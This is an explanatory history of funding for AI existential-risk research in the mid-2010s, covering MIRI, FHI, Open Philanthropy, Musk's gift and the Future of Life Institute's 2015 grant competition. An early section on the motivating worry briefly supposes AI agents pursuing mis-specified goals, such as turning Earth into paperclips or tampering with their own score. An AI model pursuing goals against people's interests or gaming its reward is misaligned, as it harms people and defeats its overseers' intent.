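# Funding for AI existential-risk research in the mid-2010s: donors, grants and research organisations

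## AI existential-risk research and its funders before 2014

Research on existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) asks whether advanced AI systems could cause a permanent catastrophe for humanity, and how people might prevent it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Before 2014 this was a tiny subject. Two institutes did nearly all of the work: the Singularity Institute in California, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford. By 2013 or 2014 each ran on roughly $1 million a year, most of it from a few rich individuals who had made their money in software and the internet. Much larger donors arrived between 2014 and 2017. The two most important were the entrepreneur Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy,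 a grantmaker that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna chiefly fund. (It went by the name Open Philanthropy Project in those years and is Coefficient Giving today.)

### The worry about goals

The fear behind most of this research is that programmers will give a very capable system an objective that leaves out something people care about, and that the system will pursue the objective anyway. Open Philanthropy's 2015 overview, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the argument, which concerns agents: software that identifies possible actions, uses a model of the world to predict where each one leads, scores the predicted outcomes and picks an action with a high score. Anything the score omits has no effect on the choice. If the score is the number of paperclips a factory makes, a powerful enough agent would have reason to turn first the Earth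 and then much else into paperclips. Nick Bostrom, the Swedish philosopher who founded FHI, made that example famous. In another of his examples, an agent given the task of settling the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, converts the solar system into computing hardware, people included. Both agents do what their programmers specified, and the harm comes from errors in the specification.

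Every step of this argument is open to dispute, and Open Philanthropy itself listed the weak points. Nobody knew when such systems would arrive. Narrower systems, or tools that do not work as agents, might come first and change the problem. An agent with a bad objective might only tamper with its own score. Progress from below human ability to far above it could also be slow. Chess programs took decades to get from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. Open Philanthropy still favoured preparing because the risk seemed plausible and the stakes were extreme, reasoning that does not depend on catastrophe being likely.

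A more practical objection is that early work might be wasted, since the biggest risks were probably decades away and other people would do the important research once the danger was plain. Open Philanthropy took this seriously, but answered that many AI researchers in one survey gave a 10% chance of machines matching people at most professions within ten years, and that a mature research community takes years to grow. The second point is an argument for field-building, which means funding intended to increase the number and standing of people who work on a subject, not just to produce results from individual projects.

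At the time, practitioners used "AI safety" to mean work explicitly aimed at preventing a catastrophe from advanced AI. The technical part belongs to computer science and mathematics. It includes proving that a program meets its specification, checking that the specification matches what people really wanted, and getting systems to learn human values so that nobody has to write them out. MIRI did more abstract work on what it came to call agent foundations, the mathematics of how an idealised agent should reason, decide and accept correction. The non-technical part, AI strategy, is research on how governments, companies and researchers should prepare. For instance, Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between rival teams to develop AI, in which a winner-takes-all prize encourages the teams to hurry and take fewer precautions.

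Neither institute had focused on deliberate misuse of AI, such as governments using it for surveillance or to run military operations. Open Philanthropy thought such misuse might matter as much as loss of control. So the choice of problems was already fairly narrow before the large donors arrived.

### The two institutes and their first donors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who had left high school to educate himself, founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The Atkinses supplied the first money. By MIRI's own account, the founders originally wanted to speed up progress towards AI smarter than people. The institute stated in its tax filings that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the online *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on Timelines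 Wiki. Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky concluded that a superintelligent machine would not necessarily follow human morality, and the institute turned to that problem.

The institute started taking donations in April 2001, after it received tax-exempt status. The first big outside donor in the chronology is Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, who led a drive in the winter of 2005–2006 that matched other donations up to $100,000. Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype, were the key funders of the field up to 2012, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, and MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists both among its major donors. Much of the institute's work in those years was outreach. It ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, while Yudkowsky wrote the essays that gave rise to the discussion site LessWrong. Around the time of the name change, it sold the conference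 and concentrated on mathematics.

FHI had the backing of Oxford University and a single rich patron, James Martin, a computing entrepreneur and futurist. In 2005 he gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. According to *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), only a small part of this went to Bostrom's new institute, enough to fund a few people for three years. The money came through what is now the Oxford Martin School, which houses interdisciplinary research.

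The best accounts of FHI's income are in Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. Anders Sandberg was one of Bostrom's first hires and wrote this history after Oxford closed the institute, so it is an insider's version, but the sums are specific:

| Source of money | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Martin School, Future of Technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
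| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private individuals | before 2016 | £760,000 |

Sandberg estimates that 60% of FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016 came from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. The first grant came to less than £200,000 a year, and in the early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. The sources differ slightly on when Martin's money stopped. Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* dates the end of direct funding to 2012, whereas Sandberg describes a second £1.2 million running to 2014. Both dates could be right if the School did not count the technology programme as direct funding.

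Martin was not paying for AI safety in particular. FHI spent its first years largely on the ethics of human enhancement, for example through drugs that might improve memory. It made AI a main subject only around 2011, when it held its first conference on AI and hired Armstrong as a technical safety researcher. Daniel Dewey joined in 2012. The institute could change direction because its largest grants covered very broad questions about the future.

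### Why science funders paid for so little of it

Sandberg's explanation is that academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home in an established discipline, and that FHI started with none of these. It sounds right, but FHI did raise public and company money. Its first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was ENHANCE, which the European Union funded to study the ethics and social effects of human enhancement. Amlin paid for work on whether insurers who all rely on the same imperfect catastrophe models might fail together. After Bostrom's 2014 book the European Research Council awarded €2 million for a project on making decisions under radical uncertainty. (Sandberg's percentages leave out the European money, so they understate how much FHI drew from public sources.)

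None of these grants was for AI risk, so the claim holds only in a narrower form. Conventional funders would pay this group of people, but for work on neighbouring subjects. According to Sandberg, researchers produced the promised ENHANCE reports while protecting time for the questions they cared about, and wrote some papers in those years mainly for the funding. He calls the Amlin work useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI later handed it on to others.

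Funders preferred other subjects, but they may have had few AI-risk proposals to turn down. In 2015 Open Philanthropy found that very few researchers were dedicated to the problem, and that hardly any of them had real expertise in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. Most senior computer scientists had not engaged with the arguments at all. When a funder did offer money that year, it received about 300 applications. This is weak evidence of earlier interest, because people apply for whatever money is on offer, but it suggests that a lack of researchers does not fully explain any earlier shortage of proposals.

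### Effective altruism and *Superintelligence*

Effective altruism is a movement, and a small academic field, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time and then do it. Much of it started in Oxford. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, had found that health programmes in poor countries differed in cost-effectiveness by several orders of magnitude, so a donor who chose carelessly could lose almost all of the benefit. In 2009 he met William MacAskill, then a graduate student, and together they set up Giving What We Can, whose members give 10% of their income to charities they judge effective. Similar reasoning about cost-effectiveness led from causes such as malaria to AI. If one counts the people who could live in the future, even a small reduction in the chance of extinction looks enormously valuable, and work on a neglected risk looks very cost-effective.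 FHI supplied the movement with its thinking about existential risk, and Sandberg credits effective altruism with teaching FHI to pick topics by counterfactual effect, meaning what would happen only because of FHI's work.

Several of the donors and recipients belonged to the movement or had ties to it, and they knew each other well before the large grants. Staff at GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, were talking to the Singularity Institute by 2011, partly because GiveWell's readers kept showing an interest in it. In 2012, however, GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky published a critique of the institute. One of his objections was that AI tools that do not act as agents could plausibly be developed before agents, which would change how people should prepare.

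Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, grew out of the AI chapter of a book on existential risks in general that he had begun in 2009. It argues that AI could go very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and that the result could be one extremely powerful agent with objectives at odds with human interests. The book became a bestseller. Musk and Bill Gates praised it in public, and Sam Altman, who had just taken charge of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the subject, as Ough recounts. Critics answered Bostrom in an online discussion, *The Myth of AI*, but Open Philanthropy thought many of them were attacking a weaker argument than his, about machines with hostile emotions.

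FHI's income rose substantially afterwards, and Sandberg links the rise to the book. The book's own effect is hard to isolate, because machine learning was advancing fast and a new charity, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), was also drawing attention to the field. In early 2015 FLI brought researchers and donors together at a conference in Puerto Rico. It also published an open letter, signed by many prominent AI researchers, that called for more work on making AI "robust and beneficial". Open Philanthropy was interested in the subject before any of this, and it recommended the book without endorsing all of its arguments. *Superintelligence* probably mattered most for wealthy people like Musk who had not already spent years reading LessWrong.

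### How to read a grant announcement

A commitment is the total a donor announces for a grant, which may run for several years, while spending is what the recipient uses in a given year. Committed money can go unspent for a long time. Oxford's hiring freezes, for example, kept FHI from spending much of a £13.3 million grant it won in 2018.

General support is money the recipient may spend as it sees fit, whereas a project grant pays for a specified piece of work. Overheads are the part of a grant that covers the host institution's shared costs, such as buildings and payroll staff. Regranting means giving money to an organisation that uses it to make its own grants.

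Suppose a donor commits $1 million to a charity for regranting, and the charity commits all of it to a university laboratory over four years. The university takes 15% for overheads, leaving $850,000 for research, of which the laboratory spends $200,000 in the first year. Adding the two announced commitments gives $2 million, but the donor paid at most $1 million, and the first year's research cost a tenth of the announced total.

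Regranting can also obscure the original source of a donation. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, which gives lifetime totals, lists Tallinn at about $1.6 million. It has separate entries for two organisations that have distributed his money, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative ($1.1 million) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($3.4 million).

### Main funding events, 2014 to 2017

Most of these dates and sums come from Timelines Wiki and its chronology of MIRI; the sums for FHI are Sandberg's.

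- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*; Tallinn and others found FLI.
- Early 2015: Musk announces $10 million for FLI to regrant to researchers.
- 2015: FLI awards its first grants, with $1.8 million going to researchers at FHI.
- 2015: OpenAI, an AI research company, starts with support from Musk and Altman.
- 2015: Thiel makes what appear to be his last donations in the field.
- 2016: Open Philanthropy makes AI safety a focus area and gives MIRI $500,000 in general support.
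- 2016: The Center for Human-Compatible AI opens at the University of California, Berkeley.
- 2017: Open Philanthropy makes grants of $30 million to OpenAI, $3.75 million to MIRI and £1.6 million to FHI.
- 2017: The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative launches, and Tallinn funds its grants programme.
- 2017: Cryptocurrency prices soar, and several people who grew rich from them donate to MIRI.

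## Estimates of total spending, 2014 to 2017

The fullest estimate of the field's spending in these years comes from *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a short guest post by Sebastian Farquhar for AI Impacts, a small nonprofit that studies how fast AI might progress. The post also ran on the blog of the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity. Farquhar put total spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and forecast $10.5 million for 2017. Some of these figures rest on rough guesses and conversations with people in the field, so the second decimal place is not reliable.

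He divided the money by type of work, in millions of dollars:

| Type of work | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research, universities | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical research, companies | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical research, nonprofits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| AI strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
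| Outreach | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
| Rationality training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | no figure |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |

The table's total for 2017 is $9.09 million, about $1.4 million below the $10.5 million figure. Most of the difference comes from the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning. Farquhar left it out of the table's forecast but included a provisional $1 million for it in his charts, which leaves about $0.4 million unexplained. His 2015 total also excludes the $920,000 the Center spent that year. Comparing $10.5 million with $6.56 million gives growth of 60% for 2017, but the like-for-like figure is about 39%.

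### Where the growth came from

Spending rose from $1.75 million in 2014 to $6.56 million in 2016, roughly doubling each year. Nonprofits, chiefly MIRI, accounted for $0.70 million of the $1.53 million increase in 2015. Companies, where Farquhar had counted no spending in 2014, accounted for another $0.70 million. In 2016 the total rose by $3.28 million. University researchers accounted for $1.22 million of this, as FLI's first grants reached them, companies for $0.90 million and AI strategy for $0.57 million. Technical research at nonprofits barely grew that year.

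Farquhar wrote that strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, but his table shows growth of 61%. The discrepancy may have arisen when he revised the post after comments. Technical spending grew by 98% that year, so the table still supports his broader point that non-technical work had fallen behind, although the gap is much smaller than he suggested.

MIRI spent $1.75 million in 2016, as much as the whole field had spent in 2014. Its budget had grown quickly, but its share of the field's spending fell from roughly half in 2014 to about 27% in 2016. It was still the largest technical group, with seven research fellows.

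By then, Farquhar counted more than 50 organisations with explicit AI safety programmes. Most must have been tiny, given that they shared $6.56 million. Subtracting MIRI, the companies and FHI, which spent about $1.4 million that year on all its subjects, leaves some $1.8 million for at least 45 groups. That is around $40,000 each, or part of the cost of a postdoctoral researcher. Some groups, including one at Yale on the global politics of AI, paid low salaries or none.

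### How Farquhar counted

He included organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, either because they described themselves that way or because people in the field pointed him to them. He left out computer scientists who worked on verification, transparency or control for other reasons, and people who worked on near-term AI policy. Some of that work might well matter for safety, but he found it hard to judge which parts did or to get the budgets. His total is therefore a reasonable measure of spending by people who thought they were working on AI safety, but it poorly reflects how much relevant research existed.

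If an organisation worked on AI safety only part of the time, he counted a share of its budget based on its mix of projects. This matters most for FHI, which also studied other catastrophic risks.

Farquhar tried to record money in the year it was used. For the grants FLI awarded in 2015, he applied the same payout schedule to every recipient: nothing in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and 32% later. The delay allows for the months universities take to process grant money. He took the percentages from aggregate data and accepted that they would be wrong for individual grants.

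Farquhar's estimates of company spending were his most speculative. He asked some of the researchers, and others outside the companies, how much of each person's time went on safety. He then assumed that each researcher cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. At that rate, his $1.60 million for 2016 would pay for about 5.3 full-time researchers, up from 2.3 in 2015. He thought that Google DeepMind, the London AI laboratory, had three or four at the end of 2016, and that OpenAI and Google Brain, another of Google's research groups, had between 0.5 and 1.5.

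Those headcounts fit the $1.60 million figure, but most of the DeepMind researchers arrived right at the end of 2016, so the company would have spent very little on them that year. Unless Farquhar included other people whom he did not mention, the figure looks more like a year-end rate of spending than what the companies spent during the year.

To avoid counting regranted money twice, Farquhar tried to list it only where the work took place. For instance, the Strategic AI Research Centre received money from Musk and Open Philanthropy through FLI, and he listed it only under FHI. He warned that, given the amount of regranting, some money might still have been counted twice.

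The payout schedule also gives a rough idea of how much of the 2016 total goes back to FLI's competition. FLI awarded about $7 million, and 37% of this is $2.6 million, or about two-fifths of everything the field spent that year. Counting only technical research at universities gives 19%, but this misses the grants for strategy, ethics and outreach and those to nonprofits, so the higher figure is probably closer. The ethics row behaves just as one would expect if FLI paid for all of it: it falls from $0.19 million to $0.16 million in 2017, the same proportion as from 37% to 31%. (FLI also funded the research project behind Farquhar's estimate, though nothing in the method obviously flatters it.)

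### What happens if the assumptions change

The totals below, again in millions of dollars, come from changing one assumption at a time and leaving the rest of Farquhar's numbers alone.

| Assumption | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | Growth, 2014 to 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar's own | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 3.75 times |
| Company researchers cost $150,000 | 1.75 | 2.93 | 5.76 | 3.29 times |
| Company researchers cost $600,000 | 1.75 | 3.98 | 8.16 | 4.66 times |
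| No companies | 1.75 | 2.58 | 4.96 | 2.83 times |
| Technical research only | 0.95 | 2.35 | 4.66 | 4.91 times |
| A tenth of FLI's grants spent in 2015, not 2016 | 1.75 | 3.98 | 5.86 | 3.35 times |

Spending nearly tripled even in the version that shows the least growth. The doubling in 2016 is much more sensitive to timing. If FLI's recipients had spent a tenth of their money in 2015, growth in 2016 would have been 47% instead of 100%, without any change in what people in the field did.

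Doubling the cost of a company researcher adds $1.6 million to the 2016 total without adding any research. Several key researchers had moved from nonprofits and universities to companies, and Farquhar warned that such a move could multiply a person's measured cost by about ten without a matching change in their output. Ten times seems too much for someone leaving MIRI, whose whole budget came to $250,000 per research fellow. But that budget also paid for support staff and workshops, so the fellows themselves cost considerably less.

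Widening the scope could change the total more than any of these adjustments. Robert Wiblin, in a profile of AI risk for the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, put spending on AI safety at $9 million in 2017 and estimated that the world spent over 100 times as much on speeding up AI, which would be at least $900 million. If 1% of the research this money paid for also helped with safety, including it would double the total. Nobody knows the true percentage, and Farquhar was probably right not to estimate it, but the total depends heavily on who counts as a safety researcher.

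### Other counts of the time

Open Philanthropy's 2015 overview put the annual budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million each, or $2 million together. Farquhar's figure for 2014 is $1.75 million, but the two sources are closer than these numbers suggest because they counted FHI differently. Open Philanthropy used a 2013 budget of about £700,000 for the entire institute, while Farquhar counted only its work on AI. If his strategy row for 2014 is essentially FHI, he included $800,000, perhaps three-quarters or four-fifths of what the institute spent.

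For MIRI, Open Philanthropy used income, which was $1,237,557 in 2014, while Farquhar put the institute's spending at no more than $950,000. Both figures can be right, since a charity can save part of its income. Spending is the steadier guide to how much research was going on, because income at a charity of this size varies a lot. MIRI had raised slightly more in 2013, but only because of a single donation of about $525,000.

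Wiblin's estimates for the whole field, published by 80,000 Hours, appear to be Farquhar's figures after rounding, so they should not be treated as confirmation of them. Wiblin gave $3 million for 2015 and $9 million for 2017, while Farquhar gave $3.28 million and, in his table, $9.09 million. Wiblin's summary table also has "$10m of annual funding", which is close to the $10.5 million in Farquhar's charts.

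Wiblin's profile shows how estimates of total spending affected advice about where people should give and work. 80,000 Hours compared problems partly by how neglected they were, on the theory that the first people to work on something make the easiest discoveries, and it gave AI risk 8 points out of 12 for neglectedness. It also guessed that doubling the effort would reduce the risk by around 1%. Taken literally, this means another $10 million a year would buy a reduction of around 1%. If the field were already spending $20 million, the same reduction would cost twice as much, and AI safety would look like a worse use of additional money.

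### The forecast for 2017

Farquhar called his 2017 numbers "a very loose guess". The new university centres had money, but their spending depended on how quickly they could hire, and he had not checked his assumptions with them. Wiblin likewise thought that technical research had a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers. Farquhar also left out a second round of FLI grants and a planned centre under Yoshua Bengio, a prominent machine-learning researcher. His oddest forecast is for outreach, which rises from $0.17 million to $1.10 million, an increase that makes up over a third of the table's forecast growth, even though he described outreach projects as small elsewhere in the post.

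The forecast soon looked low, at least compared with the money donors were promising. *Changes in funding* appeared on AI Impacts in February 2017, and in March Open Philanthropy made its $30 million grant to OpenAI. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field built on a database of 323 events, puts Open Philanthropy's grants for technical safety at $1.19 million in 2015, $6.56 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017. Even without the OpenAI grant, the 2017 figure is $13.2 million, more than Farquhar expected from everyone combined.

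These figures are commitments, so comparing them with Farquhar's spending figures can mislead. Open Philanthropy's grants for 2016 come to $6.56 million, the same as Farquhar's total for the field that year, but this is a coincidence and does not mean that Open Philanthropy paid for all AI safety research in 2016. Most of its total appears to be one grant of $5.6 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which opened only in August and cannot have spent much of the money by December.

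OpenAI's grant raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. If the company spent the money evenly over three years, that would be $10 million a year, about as much as Farquhar forecast for the whole field. But the grant was for general support, and OpenAI also did plenty of research that he would not have counted. A proper test of the forecast would require sorting the spending in each organisation's 2017 accounts by his rules. The grant totals make it likely that his forecast was too low, mainly because of OpenAI, but they are not enough to work out by how much.

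### Later totals, and AI research as a whole

Spending soon exceeded every figure in Farquhar's table. Hilton, in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a later profile for 80,000 Hours, put spending in 2020 at around $50 million. The best current figures come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running digest of donors in the field. The sums it lists for 2025 total roughly $550 million, including $400 million from Open Philanthropy, and the sums expected for 2026 total about $1.8 billion.

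There is some reason to doubt the second figure. It includes $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and the bulletin's compiler calculated this amount by doubling the total for the first half of the year. Another $250 million is an estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025. Some money appears in more than one row because the funders give to each other, and the list excludes government funding and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams.

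The sources also disagree with each other. The *Genealogy* finds only about $335 million in itemised grants for 2024, 2025 and the first half of 2026, even though it includes government programmes. It counts only individually identifiable grants, which probably explains much of the difference. Still, a gap this wide suggests that the field has become harder to measure as it has grown.

Dividing $550 million by $6.56 million gives growth of 84 times since 2016, but this compares grants with spending, and the category now covers more kinds of work. The OpenAI Foundation's programme, for example, includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Comparing Open Philanthropy with itself is somewhat fairer. Its technical grants of $6.56 million in 2016 had grown to $400 million by 2025, about 60 times as much, though the later sum covers more than technical research. *FAR.AI Secures Over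 $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that the research nonprofit FAR.AI won commitments in 2025 worth more than four times what the entire field spent in 2016.

In the mid-2010s, AI research in general already received far more money than AI safety research. Wiblin's ratio implies at least $900 million a year, and elsewhere in the same profile he wrote of "billions". OpenAI alone had $1 billion in pledges, though these might not all be paid. Biomedical research, by his estimate, received 26,000 times as much as AI safety, or about $234 billion a year. More recently, AI companies raised over $200 billion in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026). This is more than 360 times the bulletin's total for safety grants, but companies can spend investors' money on anything from chips to sales staff, so the ratio doesn't show whether safety's share of research has fallen since Wiblin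 wrote.

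## The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant competition

FLI ran its first grant competition in the first half of 2015 as an open request for proposals. Open Philanthropy, which provided some of the money, considered it the first such request on AI safety that explicitly tried to fund mainstream academics. FLI was then about a year old. Its president, Max Tegmark, was a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and unpaid volunteers did most of the work.

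### The conference and Musk's pledge

The competition grew out of a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on 2–5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) counted 79 participants in its *2015 Annual Report* (2016). Tallinn paid for the event, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2015), which he had co-founded and which helped organise it. FLI excluded journalists and banned people from repeating a participant's remarks without permission, so that people would speak frankly. It did not make the conference public until it was over. The LessWrong post *Slides online from "The Future of AI"* reported that the guests included Musk, all three founders of DeepMind and Thomas Dietterich, a prominent machine-learning researcher.

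In the talks, Bostrom discussed superintelligence and Michael Osborne, also from Oxford, presented his research on how automation would affect jobs, according to the Future of Humanity Institute. The open letter that followed came with a document of research priorities that covered economics, law and computer security as well as the control of very advanced systems, so a researcher could sign without accepting any of Bostrom's argument. The heads of AI research at several large companies signed it, and it had over 8,600 signatures by the end of the year.

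On 15 January Musk announced that he would give FLI $10 million for a research programme. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he said in the press release, which Robohub reprinted as *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). FLI says the letter moved him to give. But Musk was at the conference and already knew Bostrom's book, so the letter may have influenced the timing of the gift more than his interest in the subject.

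### What the call offered

FLI published its call a week later. These are the main dates, mostly from the Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015):

| Date in 2015 | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 January | FLI publishes the call |
| 1 March | Deadline for short first proposals |
| About 21 March | FLI invites some applicants to write full proposals |
| 17 May | Deadline for full proposals of up to 15 pages, or 20 for a centre |
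| Late June | The review panel meets to choose the winners |
| 1 July | FLI announces the awards |
| 1 September | The grants start |

Applicants had less than six weeks to write a first proposal, though it needed only 300 to 500 words, a rough budget and a CV.

The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered about $6 million of Musk's $10 million donation, and the institute kept the rest for later rounds. Project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 would fund a small team for up to three years. Centre grants of up to $1.5 million would establish a research centre on AI policy. Researchers in any country could apply, with or without academic credentials.

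FLI required proposals to aim at making AI more robust or beneficial, rather than only more capable. It gave priority to work that would still matter if AI became far more capable than it was then, but it also accepted work on near-term problems if solving them was likely to be an important first step. A computer scientist who worked on proving programs correct could therefore make a fair case for being eligible, even if they had never considered superintelligence.

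FLI also tried to avoid funding research that would have happened anyway. It warned that a good candidate for one of its grants would generally be a poor candidate for the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main public funder of American computer science, and vice versa. FLI's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) added that it would reject existing research that applicants had merely repackaged to fit the call. This is hard to enforce because reviewers mostly have to rely on applicants' descriptions of their own plans. Open Philanthropy wrote in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) that it had become somewhat more worried about repackaged proposals.

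### Overheads and yearly payments

FLI capped overheads at 15%. If a university adds its overheads on top of the research costs, a $250,000 grant leaves about $217,000 for research at a 15% rate, but only about $167,000 at 50%. FLI told applicants that because of this cap, its grants would pay for as much research as considerably larger federal ones. A university might not agree to such a low rate, so FLI offered to suggest other organisations that could administer the money. A few winners appear to have used one. Two of the awards, for example, went to people listed under a nonprofit called Theiss Research.

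The Silicon Valley Community Foundation held the money in a donor-advised fund, which meant that FLI recommended who should get grants and the foundation made the payments.

Musk's money also came with the condition that FLI pay it out evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. If the panel used the full $2 million for the first year and $300,000 of it went to one-year projects, the remaining projects would need only $1.7 million in each of the next two years, leaving $600,000 of the $6 million unused. FLI could use the whole budget only if every project ran for three years and cost about the same each year.

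FLI issued most of its three-year grants as a series of one-year grants, and a committee would decide each year whether to renew, cut or increase them. Some grantees later told Open Philanthropy that this made it harder to plan their work and to get universities to approve new posts.

### Two rounds of review

Nearly 300 applicants requested a total of $105 million, or about $350,000 each. At that average, $6 million would have funded only 17 of them. FLI kept the names of its 16 reviewers secret but described them as experts in AI, law and economics, mostly professors.

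After the first round FLI emailed the finalists and urged them to ask for less. It expected the final reviewers to prefer many small projects to a few large ones. A $250,000 project would therefore have a much better chance than a $500,000 one, and a $100,000 project a better chance again. "Please do whatever you can to lower your project's budget", the email ended, in the text that appears in GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). FLI had a reasonable aim here, since more grants meant more researchers trying out the subject, but applicants had just over a month to redesign their projects if they received the advice around the middle of April. (The email carries no date.)

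Open Philanthropy took part in the review before it had given any money. Howie Lempel, who ran its work on global catastrophic risks, read the first-round proposals with help from Dario Amodei, a machine-learning researcher who advised Open Philanthropy and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Amodei also joined FLI's review panel. He argued for 11 proposals to go through to the second round, and 10 did. Four of those won grants and the panel rejected four. Open Philanthropy's notes do not record whether the other two were rejected or had already been withdrawn.

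Open Philanthropy thought the 10 proposals would probably have been rejected in the first round without Amodei's support. Four of them won grants, which it took as a sign that he had been useful. This is fairly weak evidence. Amodei seems to have attended the panel's later meetings too, so the panel was not judging his choices independently. FLI has also not published the number of finalists, so outsiders cannot check whether four out of 10 was better than the usual success rate.

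Besides Amodei, GiveWell had several other ties to the competition's applicants and organisers. Daniel Dewey of FHI, who did much of the administrative work for the competition, was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who helped GiveWell decide on the grant. Five applicants had worked for FHI or had a formal association with it. MIRI's executive director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts, and his predecessor had become a GiveWell analyst. GiveWell itself disclosed all of this. Some overlap was hard to avoid because so few people worked on AI risk, but Open Philanthropy's praise for the panel's decisions still came from people with friends among the applicants. Dewey later joined Open Philanthropy, which drew on his judgements in its 2017 review of the competition.

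### Why Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000

After reading the first-round proposals, Open Philanthropy concluded that with $6 million, FLI would have to turn down several promising ones. Around May it told FLI to expect at least $1 million. Its representatives attended the panel's meeting in late June and concentrated on the proposals near the cut-off. They settled on $1,186,000 because that would cover every proposal the panel had put in its strongest group. *Future of Life Institute*, an entry in the grant records of Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, dates the award to August, a month after FLI announced the winners.

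Open Philanthropy considered whether Musk might have paid for the extra projects himself, since he had promised another $4 million and FLI could have asked to bring some of it forward. It thought this unlikely because the $6 million limit had been in place from the start. It also thought some of the researchers might have found money elsewhere, but this did not concern it much because it cared about the competition as a whole and justified the grant partly as field-building. Good applicants who lost only for lack of money might give up on AI safety, and Open Philanthropy wanted academics to feel that applying had been worth their time.

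Another major reason the Open Philanthropy Project considered the grant, which it stated more plainly in 2017, was the hope that FLI would give a potential funder more say in the process. It did gain influence, both through Amodei's place on the panel and through Lempel, who persuaded FLI to change some of its messages to applicants. Lempel also helped redesign about ten budgets, partly by spreading them over three years to suit the condition on Musk's money. He later thought that taking part had been worth the money, but was less sure that it had been worth his time.

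In 2017 Open Philanthropy estimated that about eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding cutoff when it decided to give its $1,186,000. The size of the contribution supports this estimate, since eight projects of average size would have cost $1.19 million. But Open Philanthropy acknowledged that FLI might have funded some of the eight anyway by reducing the other grants. It had been more confident in 2015, when it thought it very unlikely that the competition would otherwise have funded these proposals.

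### The 37 awards

FLI described the winners as 37 research teams. Strictly, there were 32 research projects, one centre and four grants for conferences and teaching. The Future of Life Institute printed the sum for each in its annual report for 2015. The table sorts them by subject, going by their titles and summaries:

| Subject | Grants | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting AI to learn or respect human values and intentions | 8 | $1,414,689 | 21% |
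| Coping with errors, attacks and unfamiliar situations | 6 | $1,059,581 | 16% |
| Proving that software behaves correctly | 3 | $337,563 | 5% |
| Other technical research | 7 | $1,020,000 | 15% |
| Policy, law, ethics, economics and forecasting | 8 | $924,190 | 14% |
| Policy centre at Oxford and Cambridge | 1 | $1,500,000 | 22% |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $448,807 | 7% |
| Total | 37 | $6,704,830 | 100% |

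Some projects could go in more than one row. A $200,000 study of the threats that AI poses to the financial system, for instance, is in the policy row but might well belong with the technical work. Even so, the broad split is close to what FLI had predicted. It expected to spend about half the money on computer science and 35% on policy, law, ethics and economics, and the actual shares were 57% and 36%. Education and conferences received 7% instead of the expected 15%.

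The largest project grant, $342,727, went to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. His was one of several projects on getting AI systems to learn human values. Owain Evans at Oxford received $227,212 for another. The usual methods infer people's preferences from their choices and assume that they choose as well as possible, so someone who keeps putting off a tax return would appear not to mind the fine. Evans proposed methods that allow for procrastination, impulsiveness and poor planning.

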